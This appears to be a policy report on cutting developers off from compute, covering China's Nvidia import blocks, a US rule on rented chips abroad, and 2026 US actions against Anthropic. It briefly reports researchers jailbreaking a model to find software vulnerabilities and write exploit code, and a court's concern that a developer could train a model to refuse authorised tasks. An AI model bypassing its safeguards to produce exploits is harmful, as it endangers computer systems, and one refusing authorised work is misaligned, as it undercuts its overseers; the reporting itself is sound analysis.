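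Prices on the unofficial market also suggest a severe shortage. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year before. Chips were scarce everywhere in 2026, but chip rental prices outside China had not risen nearly as much. In November, the Washington Post found traders in Shenzhen openly offering Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China, according to Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026).

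Such leaks may matter less to a large developer than they seem to. Reuters' sources said intermediaries supplied small quantities of H200s. At the October price, 10,000 of them would cost about 7.5 billion yuan, or $1.1 billion, without an Nvidia warranty. Renting was a bigger gap in the block. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia, beyond the reach of Chinese customs. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Washington moved to restrict this in November.

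### Why Beijing did it

Industrial policy explains most of the pattern. Beijing feared that heavy imports of American processors would hold back its own chip industry, and it turned against the H20 when it judged that Chinese chips had caught up. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign ones if the site was less than 30 per cent complete. Beijing then granted exemptions mainly for training, where domestic chips were weakest. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) read the July decision as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. Industrial policy explains the workstation card less well, because companies wanted it mainly for inference. Perhaps Chinese factories were by then too far behind demand for Beijing to hold to its preference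 for domestic chips.

Security concerns may well explain China's limits on government use of Nvidia chips, but they don't explain why Beijing let in some H200s for private companies and held back the rest. Officials did point to security. The internet regulator had publicly raised the question of backdoors, and the advice against the H20 was strongest for government work. The January customs notice also coincided with a separate ban on foreign cybersecurity software. But a government that believed Nvidia's chips could spy on their users or shut down on command would hardly let ByteDance and Tencent have 10,000 each.

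A third theory is that Beijing was bargaining with Washington. The timing supports this, since both blocks came soon after the United States had agreed to sell the chip in question, and in January Trump was due to visit Beijing in April. Tom's Hardware reports that some sources saw the earlier refusal of the H20 as leverage in trade talks. The American government also had money at stake, because Trump had said it would take a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales. But Beijing kept the block largely in place for the rest of the year, and reports attribute the July loosening to demand for compute and mention no American concession. Bargaining may have influenced when Beijing acted, but it does not explain well why the restrictions lasted so long.

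### What Beijing's block withheld on its own

In September an Nvidia spokesperson complained of both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits" on American imports. Which government's restrictions mattered more depended on the chip. American rules alone kept the newer Blackwell data-centre chips out of China. Both governments restricted the H20, one after the other. The H200 shows Beijing's policy most clearly, because from January to November 2026 Washington was willing to license it and Nvidia was willing to ship it.

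The chips in Hong Kong are therefore the best measure of what China's border controls alone kept out. If there really were 600,000, they had as much processing capacity as 600,000 H100s, or about an eighth of what Google owned at the end of 2025. Unpublished instructions were enough to keep this large amount of compute from an industry that was short of it.

China's import blocks are weaker evidence of how a block would affect a single developer that a state wanted to hurt. Beijing restricted all its large developers at once, so none of them lost customers to a Chinese rival with unrestricted access to H200s. They could all still buy domestic chips, as Beijing wanted them to. Beijing also gradually eased the restrictions when the shortage began to hold the developers back, whereas a government trying to weaken a developer would take that shortage as a sign that the block was working.

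## The US rule on rented chips and the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Chinese developers could get round both governments' restrictions by renting Nvidia machines in other countries. A US rule began to block these rentals on 19 November 2026. A week later Reuters reported that Z.AI was late with its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI might need twice as long between major releases if it lost its rented chips abroad. This is the most recent evidence on how soon lost compute slows a developer, but it is mostly evidence about expectations. The rule had had little effect by then, because data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February 2027 to get a licence.

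### What the rule requires

For years BIS had treated rented computing as outside its export rules. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips from a data centre in Malaysia even if shipping those chips to China would have required a licence.

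The new rule leaves part of that position standing and works through the chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold in H100s is:

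1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives similar figures of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. These are very few chips for a frontier developer. The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta logged would have taken more than three years on 760 H100s.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of centres networked so that they can share work as one. A developer might stay under it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. This could work for answering users, since separate machines can handle separate requests, but it would work badly for training a large model, because the chips must keep exchanging results. The limit therefore fits the rule's stated purpose, which is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for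 super intelligence), as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Suppliers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Most of the capacity that Chinese companies rented abroad was in Southeast Asia.

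For a developer that rents, the most dangerous provisions concern chips already in place. The licence requirement covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for other customers can need a licence before it gives Chinese companies more than the threshold. Operators that were already above it have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". (Johnson describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the provision that Morrison Foerster cites is about data centres already providing the service.)

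Under that penalty, an operator that keeps a large Chinese customer without a licence risks losing access to Nvidia's next chips. For a business that rents out new chips, this will often matter more than losing one customer, so BIS does not need to enter a foreign data centre and disconnect anyone.

### How quickly Washington acted

The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which let the agency skip the usual notice and collect comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

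Politics partly influenced the rule's timing, since it came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of the company's dealings with China. But Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so companies that rent out chips and their customers had some warning that such a restriction was coming.

### Reported effects and predicted ones

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. The table separates what Reuters' sources and company executives said was happening by 2 December from what they expected or were still discussing.

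| Company | Happening by 2 December 2026 | Expected or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 had missed its November target | Release in early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Seeking more rented capacity in Europe | Kimi K4 around mid-2027 if all access abroad ends |
| Tencent | Revising its 2027 budget | Up to half of its Nvidia budget to go to Chinese suppliers |
| Alibaba | Revising its 2027 budget | More spending on its own chips; a lower data-centre target |
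| ByteDance | Revising its 2027 budget | More spending on its own chips |

Only Z.AI had missed a release date, and the rule probably explains little of that delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model of that size due in November should have been well into training before the rule appeared in the middle of that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that one of Reuters' sources partly blamed the delay on tougher safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. By late November, Cornelißen reports, Z.AI was aiming for the end of the year, and the rule was a reason the release might slip again.

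Companies that rent out chips may have begun turning Chinese customers away early. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, which could scare an operator into dropping a customer before the deadline. If that happened to Z.AI, the rule's effects in its first days went beyond what its terms required.

If Moonshot's Kimi K4 is late, it will also be hard to say how much of the delay comes from lost chips, because safeguards against distillation may have contributed. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy. A developer that can't copy a stronger model's answers needs more compute or more human effort to reach the same quality.

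The forecast for Moonshot is also conditional. The gap between its major releases would grow from six months to twelve or more only if it lost all its overseas access. A rough formula shows what that implies, assuming that development time is inversely proportional to compute:

new gap = old gap / (1 − share of compute lost)

A doubling of the gap corresponds to losing half the compute. The share lost could be larger, because some of the six months is spent on work that more chips would not speed up and Moonshot would look for replacements. It plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and it could train a smaller model to save time. Still, heavy dependence on foreign data centres fits a report by The Information, relayed by Cornelißen, that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

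Moonshot seems to depend more on rented chips abroad than the Chinese industry as a whole does. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). By the same formula, a developer that lost a third of its compute would take nine months between releases instead of six.

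Tencent's president, Martin Lau, gave a vaguer warning on the record, telling investors on 18 November that everyone in China had less advanced compute to work with and that training of Tencent's next models would probably be delayed. The rule took effect the next day, so Lau was presumably referring to compute that Tencent expected to lose, as well as to the H200 deliveries that Nvidia had just stopped.

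### The 2027 budgets

The large internet companies responded first in their spending plans. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (a little over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost all access to that hardware. Huawei would remain its largest domestic supplier, and Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs, might get more of the money. Alibaba planned to spend more on T-Head, its chip unit. ByteDance intended to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon while spending more on chips it designs itself.

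None of the three had decided how much to move, because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Companies had faced similar uncertainty over China's import blocks, which, unlike the US rule, were unpublished.

Chinese developers can redirect their spending more easily than they can get replacement chips. Reuters' sources said Chinese production could not keep up with demand, and the chipmaker SMIC has had trouble expanding. The same US rule made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad. It closed a route by which some had bought advanced manufacturing without individual licences. TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and generally steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. The rule restricted rented chips and an important source of substitutes at the same time, whereas Washington left Huawei's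 supply from TSMC open for another year after first restricting the company in 2019.

The companies' total spending plans suggest that they did not expect domestic chips to fill the whole gap. Three sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one said Tencent would spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If domestic chips could fill the gap, the companies could have spent the same money at home. Even so, Alibaba's capital spending in the July to September quarter was 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, and it launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in the week the rule came out.

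### Why a renter can lose chips it already uses

An owner loses installed chips only when they break, but a renter also loses them when a lease ends and the landlord will not renew it. If a developer rents 100,000 chips and its landlords end the leases on half of them, it immediately has only 50,000 left. An owner of 100,000 chips would take almost 23 years to lose that many through breakage at the middle attrition rate of 3 per cent a year, and more than seven years at 9 per cent.

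Cutting off a developer doesn't damage the chips, so in a shortage like that of 2026 the company renting them out could soon find another customer and would lose little by obeying the government. The developer, meanwhile, would struggle to find other machines.

Moonshot and Z.AI seem to illustrate the difference between renting and owning computing capacity. Moonshot rents abroad to train its models, while Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre in China with Chinese chips. A US export rule can't take away Z.AI's access to that data centre. But Z.AI, not Moonshot, had already missed a release date, and its data centre was not yet fully running, so the two companies are not a clean test of renting against owning.

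Owning chips also protects a developer only where the state issuing the order cannot restrict supplies to the data centre. The rule covers data centres that provide compute "to or for" Chinese companies, and Lau warned that it affected both companies that had built capacity outside China and those that leased it. A Chinese company with its own data centre in Malaysia could keep its chips but be unable to use them lawfully.

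### What carries over to a state's own developer

A government could use the same pressure on cloud providers against a domestic developer. If it made a provider's supply of new chips depend on dropping that developer, the provider would have a strong reason to comply. Existing contracts might not delay this much. SpaceX can end one of its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, the same period the rule gives foreign operators.

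The November rule does not cover an American company renting chips in Virginia. It applies to chips going to or moving within other countries, and to customers whose parent companies are in Macau or embargoed countries. The US government would need other powers to put the same choice to Amazon or Google, and both have far more influence in Washington than a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Both have also invested in Anthropic, so evicting it would hurt their own holdings.

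Moonshot's forecast of six extra months between releases is also a poor estimate of the delay an American developer would face. Moonshot would keep whatever compute it has in China and could seek more from Chinese chipmakers, with Beijing's encouragement. An American developer has no comparable second supply of chips outside its own government's reach. If every company that leases chips to it had to keep it below 760 H100s, it could not serve most of its customers, and the effect would be close to a seizure. A state that wanted slower pressure could let existing leases run and forbid only renewals and new capacity. The developer would then lose compute as its leases expired, and how soon it felt the loss would depend mainly on how many of them were short.

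## Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US government acted twice in 2026 against Anthropic, an American developer. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have deprived Anthropic of most of its compute. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most powerful models, and Anthropic had to take both offline for everyone. Neither action stopped a chip delivery. A court blocked Hegseth's ban within a month, and the Commerce Department withdrew its order after 18 days of shutdown and negotiation.

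### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes their working relationship with Anthropic as good until the autumn of 2025. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

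Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. The Pentagon held that the military, not a vendor, decides how to use its tools within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably object to needing a company's permission during an operation. Amodei replied that the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

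On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either ban Claude by designating the company a supply-chain risk or requisition it under the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to serve national defence.

Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later.

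### Why the ban reached Anthropic's chip suppliers

Hegseth wrote that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This covers selling to Anthropic as well as buying from it. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Nvidia makes many of the chips Anthropic uses, and the military and its contractors also use Nvidia processors. Under a literal reading, each company would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

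If all four had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost the chips it rented from them as well as its resupply.

It is unclear what the cloud companies would have chosen. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over several years. Anthropic spent about as much on compute in the first half of 2026 alone. But these companies also earn money from the military outside that contract, and a company that defied Hegseth might have feared losing its other federal business too.

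Lawyers immediately doubted that Hegseth had the power to do this. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compared the order with the "Huawei ban" of 2018, which stopped federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecoms equipment even in their private business. Congress had explicitly authorised that ban, but no comparable law supported Hegseth's order. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, agreed that the order seemed to go beyond the statute it probably relied on, but warned that the Pentagon could enforce it informally. The district court later explained that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly decline to give new work to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic.

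### The formal notice of March

On 4 March, Anthropic received two formal letters, dated 3 March, each based on a different statute. One cited 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The other letter cited 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

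Both statutes concern what the government buys. Neither letter required Amazon to stop renting chips to Anthropic. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Amodei said the notice applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. But the Pentagon did not withdraw Hegseth's broader order, and at a hearing in March its lawyers would not agree to an injunction against that order.

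The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He added that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and took the dispute to the press. Hegseth said in his notice to Congress that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026).

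Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to rebut this. The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with the memo. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, and in April government agencies began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

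The Pentagon also needed Claude. According to Tiron, Anthropic had until recently supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That helps explain why Hegseth demanded up to six more months of service from a company he had just called a security risk. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified systems, so the Pentagon's dependence was already weakening.

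### Suppliers stayed and some customers left

Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look for other models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single model.

Amazon and Google evidently did not drop Anthropic either. In April, Epoch AI still named them as Anthropic's main sources of compute. By early May, Anthropic was also renting a data centre from Elon Musk's SpaceX, a large military contractor. Hegseth's order would have forbidden that deal, but a judge had already blocked the order.

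More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and many defence contractors began looking for ways to stop using Claude. One partner switched to a rival model even for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company still grew fast, and more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban.

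The difference is probably due to what each company stood to lose. A contractor could replace Claude with another model fairly cheaply, but a cloud provider that dropped Anthropic would have lost one of its largest customers and hurt its own investment in the company.

However, the suppliers' conduct is weak evidence of what they would do under a lasting order that the courts had upheld. They faced the literal ban for less than four weeks, and after five days a formal notice gave their lawyers good grounds to ignore it. Still, technology companies had reason to resist the precedent, and four groups filing together as Industry Trade Associations (2026) supported Anthropic in court.

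### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review an order under section 4713. Anthropic challenged everything else in San Francisco.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude, and that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

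Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August. By then the government had stopped defending Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic and had conceded that no statute supported it. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had violated its right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She rejected only Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

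Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor of critical technology keeps control over its lawful uses.

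The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to that argument. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This worry applies even without remote access, because a developer can train a model to refuse tasks before delivering it. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters'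 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The judges disagreed mainly over the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers anyone who might sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the word in light of the others in the list and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, fears that the majority's reading turns ordinary licence terms into a security risk.

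On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that it would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, but it cannot order Anthropic's suppliers to abandon the company.

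### The June letter

The second action came from BIS, which had earlier cut off ZTE and Huawei. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately, without a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States.

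The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The letter named only those two models, and Anthropic could keep selling its older ones.

The dispute started when researchers at Amazon jailbroke Fable 5, meaning that they got around its safeguards. They used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. The administration said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Michael later said that Anthropic had refused to pull the model back after the government learned of the jailbreak. Officials have good reason not to wait weeks for a hearing if a model can help strangers break into computer systems.

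Anthropic thought the danger was overstated. Its tests showed that less capable models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter agreeing. In a blog post quoted by S&P Global (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It said the government had not followed such a process in this case.

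Amazon's loyalty as a supplier is less clear. It rents chips to Anthropic but also competes with it, and it helped to trigger the shutdown. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm or deny this to Congress, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

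### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Fable 5 stayed under restriction and that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after BIS imposed them.

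In return, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials access to its frontier models before release and to set aside compute for joint research. It trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

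Anthropic would probably have fixed the jailbreak anyway, since customers also want secure models. Giving the government early access and a continuing role in its releases was a larger concession. Ten days before the June letter, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models and set up a voluntary scheme for sharing them with the government before release. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of such letters makes the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define a breach or promise a hearing.

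### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal objection to the June letter is that nobody exported anything. American export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, the law can treat this as exporting the design to China.

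Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model is different from receiving its underlying technology. The user types a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and it had long left rented computing outside its rules.

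The essay suggests that the government's best reply is that access to Fable 5 gives away some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

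The legal provisions cited in the letter also fit the order poorly. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what military-intelligence use he had found, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technology.

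Kessler answered part of this at a hearing in July. He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. That explains how BIS could move so fast, but not whether it could control access to a model at all, or whether it had to give public notice, which the members had asked about.

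A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had to rule on the letter. Anthropic had complied before negotiating. Violating export rules can bring criminal penalties, so a company with 90 minutes to decide will usually obey an order even if its lawyers expect to defeat it in court.

### Export controls as a threat to other developers

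Officials have since presented the June episode as a warning. At the July hearing, Kessler said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that ignored the voluntary scheme, and that companies now knew this.

Michael went further in October, after a White House official had named export controls as one possible means of pressure. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael agreed in an interview with The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technologies, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. By then Michael was also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for the government's relations with the developers.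 He said Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

By Michael's account, Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model. It then had 90 minutes to comply, so the worldwide shutdown came about three and a half hours after the refusal. Michael was defending controls on a model the government considered unsafe, and he did not propose cutting off anyone's chip supply. But "uncooperative" is a much looser test than "unsafe", and in March he had called Anthropic hostile partly because of what it told the press.

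### What a chip order would have in common with these actions

The table separates the measures, since they fared very differently.

| Measure | Time in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | 27 days | Blocked in March, then ruled unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | About three weeks | Blocked in March, then ruled unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | Since early March | Upheld 2–1; request for rehearing pending |
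| "Is informed" letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Withdrawn in return for commitments |

In a chip cut-off, the speed of the courts matters as much as the speed of the order, because how a developer fared would depend heavily on whether it won a temporary injunction in the first few weeks. Suppose Hegseth's ban had stopped all new chips for Anthropic but left its existing ones alone. With the world's compute growing 2.6-fold a year, Anthropic's share would have fallen by about 7 per cent in the 27 days before Lin's injunction, and it could have made up most of that later. In the section 4713 case, the court refused to suspend the order, and 206 days passed between the designation and the ruling, which Anthropic lost. The same stop on deliveries would have cut its share by about two-fifths over that time.

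Anthropic won its injunction partly because officials had insulted it in public. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", and Judge Lin used both posts as evidence of retaliation. If an agency instead sent a chip supplier a short private letter that gave a technical reason and contained no insults, the developer would have much less evidence to show a judge. Still, an American developer can invoke constitutional rights, which were of little use to ZTE or Huawei when the US government cut them off.

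Anthropic made concessions in June but not in February. In February, agreeing to the Pentagon's terms would have meant dropping two limits that it considered essential to its purpose, and by refusing it lost one customer and some of that customer's contractors. In June it lost the use of its best models everywhere, and the government's demands were easier to meet. A chip cut-off would do less harm at first than the June shutdown, and the harm would grow over months, so a developer that objected to the demand on principle would have time to fight it in court.

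The June letter stopped Anthropic's newest products in an afternoon, while a chip resupply cut-off would take months to weaken them. But the shutdown also hit American customers and allied governments that used the models for cyber defence, which gave officials a reason to end it quickly. A resupply cut-off would disrupt those users far less at first, so a government could keep it up for longer, provided it had powers over chips delivered inside the United States.

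## US laws that could stop chips reaching a US developer

No US statute plainly lets an official forbid chip deliveries to a named American developer at an American site. Import laws apply mainly to goods and countries, and the importer is often a server maker or cloud provider rather than the developer. Export laws can apply to a named company, but they don't cover deliveries inside the United States. The Defense Production Act covers domestic deliveries and comes closest to providing this power, but most of it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

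### The route of one server

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's GPUs, usually in Taiwan. A packaging plant in Taiwan joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea. A contract manufacturer such as Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron then builds the finished GPUs into servers in Taiwan, Mexico or Texas.

TSMC also makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona, where it finished the first wafer in October 2025. Arizona had no plant at the time that could package the processors with their memory, so they had to go to Taiwan for that step. The table follows a server that contains an Arizona-made processor and is assembled in Mexico, because this route crosses the most borders.

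| Stage | Journey | Status under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Processor made in Arizona | Arizona to Taiwan | Export |
| Memory made in South Korea | South Korea to Taiwan | Outside US customs; US export rules apply only to some items |
| Accelerator packaged in Taiwan | Taiwan to Mexico | Re-export, if US export rules cover the chip |
| Server assembled in Mexico | Mexico to the United States | Import |
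| Server delivered | US border to data centre | Domestic delivery |

Making processors in Arizona gives the US government an extra point of control for as long as they are packaged abroad. The processors have to leave the country for packaging, and BIS could in principle require a licence for that export, whereas a server made entirely in Taiwan crosses the US border only on the way in. If packaging and assembly also moved to the United States, only the memory and smaller parts would still have to pass through customs.

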